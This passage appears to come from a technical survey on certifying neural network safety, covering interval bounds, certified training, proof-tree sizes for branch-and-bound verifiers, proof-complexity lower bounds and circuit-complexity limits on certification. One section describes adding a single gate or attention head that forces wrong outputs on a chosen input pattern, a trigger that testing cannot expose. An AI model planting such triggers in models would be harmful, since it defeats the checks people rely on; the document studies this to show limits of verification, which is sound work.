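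### Networks that intervals certify well

Some networks have accurate interval bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. This is compatible with the three-point result because a continuous function that separates two classes must pass through zero between them, and near that point an error of ε can change the sign.

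Two ReLU units in sequence can make interval bounds exact. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, because the inner unit replaces negative inputs with 0 and the outer unit caps the output at 1. Adding functions like this one together can produce any piecewise linear function of one input that never decreases, and more elaborate versions approximate functions of many inputs.

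The size of these networks is the main obstacle. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common types of unit, but its construction grows exponentially with the size of the region it covers. For a 784-pixel image, a grid with only ten steps per pixel has 10^784 cells.

Wang and colleagues also showed that such networks are hard to find. If a fast method could turn any network into an approximation with accurate interval bounds, one interval calculation on the new network would approximate the range of the original. For outputs between 0 and 1, approximating that range with any error below ½ is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. This result concerns the time needed to find a suitable network and doesn't determine how small one could be. Even a small one would not by itself certify the original,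 because certification would also require a proof that the two networks nearly agree on the whole region.

### Certified training

Developers can avoid this problem if they can still change the network's weights. In certified training, they use a convex relaxation to bound the worst error near each training example, then adjust the weights to lower that bound. The network is therefore chosen partly because it has short certificates.

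Salman and colleagues tested this on the digit network with two layers of 100 units, using a training method based on linear bounds. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the linear program left at most 17.2% of the images uncertified or misclassified, compared with 61.6% after training on adversarial examples. The error rate on unaltered images was 4.1%, compared with 3.3%. Larger changes made the cost much higher:

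| Allowed change per pixel | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack | Not certified by the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 | 15.7% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| 0.4 | 68.0% | 81.9% | 83.6% |

The last two columns differ by only a few percentage points in every row, so the certificates are close to the truth. But the classifiers that allow such close certificates are less accurate. Mirman and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 60.5%, whereas the best ordinary networks classified over 95% of unaltered images correctly.

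Training with plain intervals has usually worked better than training with tighter relaxations, although one might expect the opposite. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and others, who found that training needs a bound that changes smoothly with the weights and is not too sensitive to them. Among the common relaxations, only intervals gave such a bound. But interval training restricts the network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy suffers. Mao and colleagues suggest training with relaxations that treat several units together, since for every piecewise linear function, some network computes it and gets exact bounds from these relaxations. They have not yet developed a practical method.

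## Proofs by case splitting and how large they grow

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and relaxes each one. It always determines whether a ReLU network is safe, because the network has finitely many activation patterns. If the network is safe, the record of the run is a proof of safety. These proofs can be very large, and for some networks we can show this without assuming NP ≠ coNP.

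### What a proof tree contains

The root of a proof tree stands for the whole problem. Each inner node splits the problem into two branches, one where a chosen ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive. Each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that the constraints collected along its path contradict one another. The two branches of a split together cover every input, so the network is safe if every leaf passes its check. Xu and colleagues describe the equivalent version in which each leaf proves a bound on the output, and the tree proves the weakest of these bounds.

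Proof trees also contain lemmas, which narrow the range of a unit and can make splits unnecessary. Isac and colleagues use an example with two units in a row. The first computes y = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the second computes the output, max(0, −2y). The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Their tree splits on both units and has three leaves. But x₁ − x₂ is always at least 1, so the first unit is always active and the second unit's input is at most −2. The second unit is therefore always inactive and the output is always 0, so a verifier that derives these bounds first needs no splits.

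Many lemmas follow from the linear constraints alone, and a list of multipliers proves them. Others depend on the shape of the ReLU function. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its sum z is also at most 5. The proof of such a lemma names the ReLU rule it uses and gives multipliers for the bound that the rule starts from. A single run can derive many thousands of bounds, so Isac and colleagues store one list for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and overwrite each list when its bound improves.

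The checker goes through the tree from the root and does not have to search for anything. It confirms that each split covers both cases of an actual unit in the network, updates the bounds, checks the lemmas, and recomputes the combination of constraints at each leaf.

The tree that a verifier finds may be larger than necessary. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) shows Marabou's proof that the output of the two-unit network is never between 4 and 5. The proof has one split and two leaves, although the multipliers (2, 1, 1) prove the claim without any split. Measured proof sizes are therefore only upper limits on the length of the shortest proof.

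### The tree for the triangle network

The triangle network has six ReLU units and a true maximum of 2, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of only 3. To prove the bound of 2, we can first split on the unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). On the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, this unit is active and the opposite unit, max(0, x₂ − x₁), is inactive, so the opposite unit needs no separate split.

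The next split compares x₂ with x₃. If x₂ ≥ x₃, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ and the output is 2(x₁ − x₃). Multiplying both x₁ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≥ 0 by 2 proves that the output is at most 2. If x₃ ≥ x₂, one more split, between x₁ and x₃, determines the order. The x₁ ≥ x₂ side of the tree therefore has three leaves. The other side also has three, so the tree has five splits and six leaves, one for each order of the inputs.

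No smaller tree proves the bound with these rules. Suppose a leaf establishes that x₁ is the largest input but not how x₂ and x₃ compare. At the input (1, 0, 0), the two edges at x₁ contribute 1 each, and the relaxation allows the edge between x₂ and x₃ to contribute 1 although its true contribution is 0, so the leaf can prove only a bound of 3. The same happens if the leaf establishes only which input is smallest, or only how one pair compares.

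The six-leaf tree relies on the verifier updating the bounds of other units after a split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes such updates as the way to limit the growth of the search tree. To save time, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) updates the bounds only for the units on which it splits. On the triangle network, a verifier using this shortcut would not detect that the opposite units are inactive. At the leaf x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, its bound would be 2.5 after two splits, so it would have to keep splitting.

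### An unconditional lower bound

For larger cut networks, the number of leaves becomes unmanageable. The bound below is a calculation for this network, not a published theorem, so the full argument follows.

The cut network for the graph that joins every pair of n vertices, where n is even, has n(n − 1) ReLU units. Its true maximum is n²/4, reached by a cut with half the vertices on each side. Each proof in the system is a tree that splits on ReLU units and uses the triangle relaxation at each leaf. The lower and upper bounds for each unit at a leaf come from the cube and the splits on the path to that leaf.

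Each split states that one input is at least as large as another. The splits on a path, together with the orderings they imply, order some pairs of inputs and leave others unordered. An ordered pair contributes exactly |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the relaxed output. For an unordered pair, the difference can be anything from −1 to 1, so the relaxation lets the pair contribute 1 whatever the values of xᵢ and xⱼ, even when they are equal.

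Take any complete order of the inputs that the leaf allows, and set the top n/2 inputs to 1 and the rest to 0. This point satisfies all the leaf's splits. Each pair with one input in each half contributes 1, which gives n²/4 in total. Each pair within a half that the leaf leaves unordered adds another 1. The leaf can therefore prove the bound only if it orders every pair within each half.

The leaf can leave only the order of the two middle inputs undetermined. Let a be the smallest input in the top half and b the largest in the bottom half. If the leaf orders a and b, it determines the complete order. If it does not, swapping them gives another order that the leaf allows, with b in the top half and a in the bottom half. By the same argument, the leaf must order every pair inside these new halves. So b is below everything else in the new top half, a is above everything else in the new bottom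 half, and a and b are the only unordered pair.

A closed leaf therefore covers at most two of the n! possible orders, and every order must be covered, so the tree has at least n!/2 leaves. A tree that sorts the inputs completely proves the bound with n! leaves, so the smallest tree has between n!/2 and n! leaves.

| Inputs | ReLU units | True maximum | Leaves needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
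| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 9 | 360 |
| 10 | 90 | 25 | 1,814,400 |
| 20 | 380 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

A checker that processed a billion leaves per second would need more than 38 years for 20 inputs. The collision avoidance networks have nearly as many units, 300, but their proofs average about 13,000 leaves, so the number of units alone is a poor guide to proof size.

Weakening the claim slightly does not make the proof smaller, because each unordered pair inside a half adds a whole 1. With 20 inputs, proving that the output stays below 100.9 takes as many leaves as proving that it never exceeds 100.

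Other kinds of split also lead to very large proofs, at least for the exact bound. Suppose the tree may split on any linear inequality in the inputs, such as x₁ ≤ 0.3 or x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃. At the corner where the first ten of the 20 inputs are 1 and the other ten are 0, the output is already 100. If a leaf contains this corner, points with x₁ > x₂ and points with x₁ < x₂, the relaxation adds a positive amount at the corner, so the leaf cannot prove the bound. The same is true for every other pair of inputs within the first ten or within the last ten. Close to the corner, the first ten inputs can be in any of 10! orders, and so can the last ten. Each combination of orders needs its own leaf, so the tree has at least (10!)² leaves, or about 1.3 × 10^13.

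The same claim also has a proof of three lines:

1. The output is convex in each input, so it is largest at a corner of the cube.
2. At a corner with k ones, the output is k(n − k).
3. This equals n²/4 − (k − n/2)², which is at most n²/4.

The network and the claim are the same in both cases. The tree is long because its rules do not include the rule that a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint. A verifier with this rule could check all 2^20 corners, about a million, without using the formula k(n − k).

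The n!/2 bound does not cover verifiers that assume a counterexample exists and use that assumption to narrow the range of each unit.

### Bounds from logic and integer programming

Similar trees appear in integer programming, where the task is to find whole-number solutions to linear inequalities. In 1974, Robert Jeroslow gave a very simple hard example. The variables are 0 or 1, n is odd, and the equation is

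2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2xₙ = n.

The equation 2x₁ + … + 2xₙ = n, with n odd and each variable 0 or 1, has no solution because the left side is even. But a tree that fixes one variable at a time and allows the others to take fractional values can close a branch only after setting more than half the variables to the same value. Every path therefore has at least (n + 1)/2 splits, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. A split on the sum of the variables, into "at most (n − 1)/2" and "at least (n + 1)/2", proves the claim with two leaves. The size of a proof can therefore depend heavily on what the verifier can split on, which in a ReLU network depends on which sums the units compute.

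Logicians have proved lower bounds on proof length for related proof systems. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Cutting planes works with linear inequalities over whole numbers, adding them together and rounding the result. For example, 2x + 2y ≤ 3 gives x + y ≤ 1. Cook, Coullard and Turán showed in 1987 that cutting planes has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, but in 1997 Pavel Pudlák found other formulas for which it needs exponentially long proofs.

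Stabbing planes, which Beame and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the closest of the three to branch and bound. Its proofs are trees. Each internal node splits on whether a sum with integer coefficients is at most b or at least b + 1, and the linear inequalities at each leaf contradict each other. In 2021, Fleming and colleagues showed how to convert these trees into cutting planes proofs when the coefficients in the splits are small. The conversion lengthens the proof by much less than an exponential factor, so exponential lower bounds for cutting planes also imply exponential lower bounds for stabbing planes with small coefficients.

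The bounds for stabbing planes carry over to network verification, but Haken's bound for resolution does not carry over directly, because a leaf in a verifier's tree can use its multipliers to add up many clauses at once, which resolution cannot do. The translation from stabbing planes is a direct calculation that uses Sälzer and Lange's network for a formula with n variables. Its output is the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all variables, minus a penalty for each clause whose literals total less than 1. This output stays below n/2 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

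If a tree with L leaves proves this network safe, using splits and relaxations of the same kind as before, we can turn it into a stabbing planes proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The new proof has at most (n + 1)L leaves, and all its coefficients are 0, 1 or −1. Each split at xᵢ = ½ becomes "xᵢ is at most 0 or at least 1", and each split on a clause unit becomes "at most one literal is true or at least two are". If the splits at a leaf keep some other xᵢ away from 0 or from 1, the new tree also splits on that variable. If some fractional point met all the conditions at a new leaf and gave every clause a total of at least 1, the relaxation would let each |xᵢ − ½| equal ½ and each penalty equal 0 at that point. The relaxed output would then reach n/2, and the verifier could not have closed the original leaf. So no such point exists, and the new tree is a valid proof.

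So if a formula's stabbing planes proofs with small coefficients must be exponentially large, its network's proof trees must be exponentially large too. Like the bound for the cut network, this bound does not assume that NP ≠ coNP.

### Learned conflicts and cuts

If two branches of a tree can be closed for the same reason, each still needs its own proof. Learned conflicts remove this repetition. Suppose a path has fixed 20 units, but the multipliers at its leaf use only the constraints from "unit 3 is active" and "unit 7 is inactive". Then the property is true wherever both conditions hold in the input region, so the verifier can close every other branch that contains both. SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, get much of their speed from this technique.

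*PICID* (2025) extracts conflicts from the proofs that Marabou produces. When Marabou closes a case, PICID analyses the multipliers to find a smaller set of splits that is enough for the contradiction, and attaches a minimised proof to each conflict. *DeepCDCL* (2024) uses some threads to search for a proof and others to analyse the closed paths and add the conflicts they find to a shared pool.

Conflicts can also be reused from one verification query to the next. A conflict for one input region remains valid on any smaller region within it, provided the network is the same and the forbidden set has not grown. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves this and applies it to tasks that require many related queries, such as finding the largest distance within which an image keeps its class. In tests on three such tasks, reusing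 conflicts made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. This figure measures search time, and most of these tasks involve several proofs, so it does not show how much shorter any single proof became.

In theory, learned conflicts can shrink proofs much more than this. A tree that splits on logical variables corresponds to a resolution proof that derives a clause again every time the clause is used, whereas learned conflicts allow reuse. Some formulas have short resolution proofs even though every tree for them is exponentially large.

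However, conflicts do not help with the complete cut network. The splits in a conflict must be enough to close a leaf by themselves, and any such set of splits allows at most two orders of the inputs. Each conflict rules out at most two orders, so a proof still needs at least n!/2 conflicts.

Cuts work better here. A cut is an additional linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some relaxed behaviours violate. We start with the inequality that the three edges of any triangle contribute at most 2 in total. A group of four vertices contains four triangles, and each edge belongs to two of them, so the group's edges contribute at most (4 × 2)/2 = 4. A group of five contains five groups of four, and each edge belongs to three of them, so its edges contribute at most (5 × 4)/3, or about 6.67. The largest output is always the number of edges between two sets of vertices,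 which is a whole number, so we can round this bound down to 6.

Continuing in this way gives the exact maximum for every group size, which is 100 for all 20 vertices. The proof needs one inequality for each group of three or more vertices, or about 1.05 million, compared with at least 1.2 × 10^18 leaves. A system that let one proof cover all groups of the same size would need only 18 steps. The rounding step still depends on convexity, which guarantees that the maximum occurs at a corner. A verifier would need this guarantee before it could use these cuts.

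### How large real proofs are

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* gives the most detailed measurements of proof size so far. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on six groups of problems and counted the lists of multipliers in each proof, for both leaves and lemmas. They then removed lemmas that the proofs did not need.

The method removes unneeded lemmas by working backwards from each leaf. It finds the lemmas used in the leaf's contradiction, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. It can remove any lemma that it doesn't reach from any leaf. A second step uses slack in the contradictions to remove more lemmas. For example, if a combination of constraints gives 0 ≤ −2 and one lemma accounts for 1 of the 2, removing that lemma still leaves a contradiction, 0 ≤ −1.

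The table shows averages for the version that also considers how removing one lemma affects the rest of the proof. The averages include only problems that every version of the program solved.

| Problems | ReLU or similar units per network | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
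| Safety certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Wine classification | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Text classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Minimisation made proofs 37% to 82% shorter and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time on five of the six groups of problems. On the sixth, the wine problems, verification became slightly faster, possibly because of more efficient data structures.

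The number of lists is only a rough measure of a proof's size. The digit classifier's proofs had fewer lists than those for collision avoidance but, before minimisation, took about 25 times as long to check. Each list can have an entry for every equation in the problem, so lists for larger networks are longer. A collision avoidance network gives about 600 equations, so the average minimised proof can contain about 32 million numbers, many of them zero. The network itself has only about 13,000 weights.

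For collision avoidance, memory was a tighter limit than time. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per problem, the original program ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 problems and proved the safety property in 82. Removing unused lemmas, without the second step, prevented all the memory failures and raised the number of safety proofs to 107. The program still ran out of time on 29 problems. On the digit classifier, minimisation increased the number of proofs from 107 to between 118 and 122 of 189 problems, depending on the version. It slightly reduced the number for the wine classifier, where the proofs had fewer lemmas to remove.

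These figures come from small networks, all with fewer than 2,000 units, even though Isac, Refaeli and colleagues included every benchmark from the annual competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou runs reasonably well. Minimisation also removes only lemmas, because every leaf is necessary to the tree, so it could not reduce a proof for the complete cut network with 20 inputs to fewer than 1.2 × 10^18 leaves.

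Abstraction is meant to shorten proofs by shrinking the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes units with similar ranges and replaces their effect on the next layer with an interval. The resulting abstract network produces a set of outputs for each input. The certificate combines a proof that this set always contains the original network's output with a proof that the abstract network is safe. If the abstract network is too imprecise, the program restores some detail and tries again.

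Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs because the abstract networks have fewer units, but they have not yet measured proof sizes. The approach needs units that the proof can treat loosely, and the complete cut network has none. If we replace even one of its units with the interval from 0 to 1, that unit can contribute 1 at a corner where both of its inputs are equal. For 20 inputs, this raises the bound from 100 to 101.

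### The cost of a verified checker

Proof length is also a greater burden when the checker is itself proved correct. The correctness proof for the 2024 version of the Imandra checker was incomplete. For the 2025 version, Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the original problem has no counterexample. The proof is by induction on the tree. It uses a version of Farkas's lemma for the leaves, and shows for each split that any counterexample to the parent problem is also a counterexample to one of the two smaller problems. The result covers splits on ReLU units and splits that compare a single variable with a constant.

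The checker does not yet handle lemmas that depend on the shape of the ReLU function, so Desmartin and colleagues switched these off in Marabou for their tests. They used a vehicle collision network with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32, and kept only proofs smaller than 5 MB, which left 276 and 180 proofs. Both the Imandra checker and Marabou's own checker accepted all of them, but at very different speeds:

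| Average time per problem | Vehicle collision | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof in Imandra took over four times as long as finding it. Exact arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues attribute another part to simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search, and they expect better data structures to help. For now, the most trustworthy checker is practical only for proofs much smaller than those Marabou produces for many of the collision avoidance networks. One of these larger proofs, with 302,021 lists, would take up about 1.5 GB if it stored each entry as an 8-byte number.

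## What circuit complexity says about certification

The last section's lower bounds apply to proofs that follow particular rules. Circuit complexity studies how large a circuit of simple gates must be to compute a given function. It has results about two other kinds of certificate: lists of tests, which don't use the network's weights, and arbitrary proofs, which can.

### Networks as threshold circuits

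A threshold gate adds up its input bits with whole-number weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With three inputs and weights of 1, a threshold of 3 gives AND, and a threshold of 1 gives OR. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve.

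Two ReLU units can simulate one threshold gate. If s is a whole-number sum and θ is the threshold, then max(0, s − θ + 1) − max(0, s − θ) is 1 when s ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. Conversely, constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply numbers and add long lists of them, so they can carry out all the arithmetic of a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers if its inputs have a limited number of digits.

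*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can also simulate transformers that read n symbols and store every intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to log n. For a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, so 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic roughly fits this assumption. One program can print the circuit for every n using very little memory. The theorem covers a single pass through the model, not the repeated passes in which a model reads its own output to write a long answer.

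The later paper *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that transformers whose input is padded with polynomially many blank symbols recognise exactly the problems in a uniform version of TC0. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers with constant precision reach only AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits of "and" and "or" gates. Some newer architectures may lie outside TC0. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that padded models combining attention with recurrent layers can solve every problem in a uniform version of NC1, the class for logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have two inputs. NC1 contains TC0, but whether it is strictly larger is an open question.

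We add gates to the network's circuit that check whether the input lies in the permitted region and whether the output is forbidden. The combined circuit outputs 1 exactly on the counterexamples, so the network is safe if the circuit never outputs 1.

Constant depth limits what a network can compute, but it does not make safety easier to prove. A 3-SAT formula is a threshold circuit of depth two, with one gate for each clause and one for the final "and". Deciding whether a threshold circuit of depth two outputs 1 on some input is therefore NP-complete.

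### How many tests amount to a proof

Running a circuit with n input bits on all 2^n inputs settles whether it is safe. A smaller set of tests can prove it safe only if we already know something about the circuit, for example that it has few gates. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) measured how many tests such knowledge saves.

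The definition of a certificate starts with a class of functions and a target function in that class. A labelled example is an input paired with the target's output on it. A set of labelled examples is a certificate if the target is the only function in the class that agrees with all of them. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest certificate.

Some functions have small certificates, such as the function of n bits that outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1 or when all of them are. For n ≥ 4, computing it takes two threshold gates. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved that, among circuits with at most two gates and depth two, its smallest certificate consists of the inputs with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n ones. For n = 20, that is 232 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

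Every finite class contains some function with a small certificate. One way to find such a function is to choose an input on which two of the remaining functions disagree, keep only the functions that give the less common output, and repeat until one function remains. Each step removes at least half of the functions, so a class of 2^k functions contains one that k examples distinguish from all the others. Polynomial-size threshold circuits compute few enough functions for k to be polynomial in n.

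These small certificates no longer suffice when the class is even slightly larger. The proof uses what Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call the disjoint-disagreement principle. Suppose the class contains m functions that each differ from the target somewhere, and no two of them differ from it on the same input. An example rules out one of these functions only if the function gives the wrong output on it, so each example rules out at most one. With fewer than m examples, at least one wrong function still agrees with all the examples, so every certificate needs at least m.

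The remaining step is to find many such functions. For any t of the n input bits and any pattern of zeros and ones on them, one threshold gate can recognise the pattern by adding the bits that should be 1, subtracting those that should be 0, and checking whether the result is at least the number of ones in the pattern. For the pattern 101, the gate tests whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, which is true only for 101.

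The construction then connects this gate to the target circuit's output gate with a weight too large for the other inputs to offset. A positive weight forces the output to 1 whenever the pattern is present, and a negative weight forces it to 0. When the pattern is absent, the new gate contributes nothing and the output is unchanged. The construction adds one gate, and it adds no depth if the circuits may have depth at least two.

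There are 2^t patterns, and no input contains two of them. For each pattern, we choose the forced output that is wrong on at least half of the inputs containing it. The principle then implies that a certificate needs at least 2^t examples, for every t up to n. At t = n, each pattern is a single complete input, so a certificate must include every input. If we allow circuits with three gates, certifying the 20-bit function above takes all 1,048,576 examples instead of 232.

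The result covers every function that the smaller circuits can compute. Circuits of AND and OR gates need two extra gates and usually one extra layer for the same effect. If every gate has at most two inputs, k extra gates require at least 2^⌊k/4⌋ examples, until this number reaches 2^n.

To be safe, the circuit must output 0 on every input. For any given input, a single threshold gate can output 1 on that input and 0 on all others. So even if we know that the circuit is one threshold gate, tests alone can't prove it safe until they cover all 2^n inputs.

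### The same construction in a transformer

Circuits can simulate transformers, but this does not imply that transformers can simulate circuits, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved the transformer version directly. Their transformers use averaging hard attention, in which a head (one unit of the attention mechanism) averages only the values at the highest-scoring positions. Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. The construction adds one head to the final layer and six coordinates to the list of numbers the model stores at each position.

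Four of the coordinates record whether a position matches the chosen pattern, conflicts with it, or is not part of it. The new head gives conflicting positions a score of 2, matching positions 1, and all others 0. It reads only the positions with the highest score, and returns 0 if any position conflicts and 1 if none does.

The last two coordinates each carry a copy of this result to the output. For each copy, the model adds or subtracts the largest number it can represent. Two copies are needed because one might only cancel the original value, while two always determine the answer. The number of layers and the precision stay the same. For every function that the original architecture can compute, a certificate within the enlarged architecture again needs at least 2^t examples for every t up to n.

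### Allowing a few mistakes

Testing still requires many examples if we tolerate a small number of errors. Each wrong function above errs on at least 2^(n−t−1) inputs. If this exceeds the number of errors we allow, the tests still have to rule out all 2^t of these functions. With 30 input bits and up to 1,000 permitted errors, we can take t = 19, so a certificate needs at least 524,288 examples.

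Certification needs far fewer examples if it tolerates a fixed percentage of errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis note that a polynomial number of well-chosen examples is then enough for circuits of polynomial size, or transformers with polynomially many parameters. But an error rate of 1% on 30-bit inputs allows about 10.7 million counterexamples, so the guarantee is weak if a single bad output can do serious harm.

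### Tests on binary addition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also ran experiments on a task with a known correct answer. The input is two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and the function accepts if the sum is correct. Two threshold gates can compute this function. For each possible first number, there is a third gate that, when added, makes the circuit accept every proposed sum whenever that number appears first.

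With 10-bit numbers, there are 1,024 such faulty circuits, each wrong on about one in 1,025 of the 2.1 billion possible inputs. No two are wrong on the same input, so exposing all of them takes at least 1,024 tests. With random tests, it takes about 7,100 to reduce the expected number of undetected circuits to one. A trigger that depends on all 31 input bits is far harder to find, and by the theorem, ruling out every three-gate alternative requires testing all 2.1 billion inputs.

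In the second experiment, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis looked for errors that arise in training without being planted. They trained four-layer transformers with about 205,000 parameters on the intermediate sums and carries as well as the final answers. They accepted a model only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, a check included the correct sum and every incorrect sum that differs from it in one bit. They then tested 150 accepted models at each length on the quarter of all pairs they had set aside.

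| | 8-bit numbers | 10-bit numbers | 12-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Models with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median number of errors in those models | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Fewest examples that expose all of them | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The faulty models rarely made the same mistakes. At 10 bits, no two of the ten were wrong on the same test example, so exposing them all takes ten examples. Choosing those ten requires knowing where the errors are. Random sampling from the test set would need 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing every faulty model. The sample has to be this large mainly because one of the models makes only a single error.

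Focusing the tests on likely errors helped, but it did not catch every faulty model. Many of the errors involved wrong sums that differed from the correct one in one of the three highest bits. Restricting the tests to these sums and the correct ones cut the 10-bit test set to a third of its size and kept 90.3% of the inputs on which some model failed. At 12 bits, however, one faulty model made no errors in the restricted set.

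These numbers come from particular models on particular test sets, where most of the models made no errors. They do not establish how the number of tests grows with n for trained networks. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training favours functions that are easier to certify than the worst case.

### What reading the weights changes

All these bounds apply to a tester who knows only that the function belongs to some class. Someone who has the weights knows exactly which function the network computes, so they need no examples to identify it. They must still prove that the function is safe, which may be easy.

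Knowing a network's weights can make a proof about it much shorter. For example, proving that a single threshold gate with 1,000 binary inputs never outputs 1 takes 2^1000 tests if we can't see its weights. If we can, we only need to add up the positive weights, which gives the largest sum the gate can reach. If that sum is below the threshold, the gate never outputs 1. Otherwise, setting the inputs with positive weights to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a counterexample.

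Deeper threshold circuits have no such shortcut in general. If NP ≠ coNP, some of them never output 1 but have no polynomial-size certificate of this, even when the checker can read every gate. But this doesn't rule out certificates far smaller than the 2^n entries needed to list every input.

### Beating exhaustive search

A theorem of Ryan Williams explains why it is hard to narrow this gap. *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (Oliveira 2018), a survey with text from 2013, presents the theorem and a simplified proof. By this theorem, any method that decides whether a polynomial-size threshold circuit ever outputs 1, and does so faster than exhaustive search, would prove that TC0 does not contain all of NEXP, a class of problems that may need exponentially long evidence.

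The improvement can be very small. A running time of 2^n/s(n) is enough if s(n) grows faster than every polynomial, as n^(log n) does. At n = 1,000, that would reduce 2^1000 steps to about 2^901. Oliveira points out that the method may also guess a certificate and check it. A proof system would therefore be enough if it has a certificate for every polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuit that never outputs 1, and if checking each certificate takes at most 2^n/s(n) steps.

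The proof is by contradiction, and its main step is a safety claim. Suppose that such a proof system exists and that TC0 contains NEXP. Take any problem whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check in 2^n steps. A standard translation turns each instance into a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2^n clauses. The formula is too long to write out in the time available, but a polynomial-size circuit D can compute any single clause from its number.

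If the answer is "yes", some assignment satisfies the formula, but this assignment is also very long. A theorem of Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson shows that if small circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, then some satisfying assignment can be compressed into a polynomial-size circuit E that computes the value of any variable from the variable's number.

A program can therefore guess E and build a circuit B from D and three copies of E. Given a clause number, B uses D to look up the clause and the copies of E to look up the values of its three variables, and outputs 1 if the clause is false. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when B never outputs 1. Running B on every clause would take about 2^n steps, but the program can guess a certificate that B never outputs 1 and check it in fewer. Every problem with evidence that takes 2^n steps to check would then have evidence that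 takes noticeably fewer, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem.

B need not have constant depth, so the program guesses an equivalent threshold circuit for each gate of B in turn. At each gate, it uses another certificate to confirm that the new circuit always gives the same output as the gate it replaces.

Williams applied the theorem to ACC, the class for constant-depth circuits with "and", "or" and "not" gates and gates that test whether the number of ones in their input is divisible by a fixed m. He found an algorithm for these circuits that is faster than exhaustive search, which proved that ACC does not contain NEXP. For threshold circuits, Oliveira cites an algorithm by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Schneider that works only on small circuits. In 2013, nobody could rule out that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth two solve every problem in NEXP.

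The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT by Strassle and Subercaseaux also covers only small circuits. If the gates count their inputs without weights and the number of connections is at most a fixed multiple of n, we can translate the circuit into a formula of length proportional to n, and the algorithm takes far fewer than 2^n steps. A circuit with n² connections gives a formula with about n² variables, and the guaranteed running time is longer than that of trying all 2^n inputs. Williams's theorem requires an improvement over exhaustive search for circuits of every polynomial size.

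Certificates of polynomial size would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Certificates slightly shorter than 2^n would instead imply that TC0 does not contain NEXP, which most theorists think is true. Williams's theorem is therefore not evidence against these longer certificates, but it shows that proving they always exist would also settle a difficult question about circuits.

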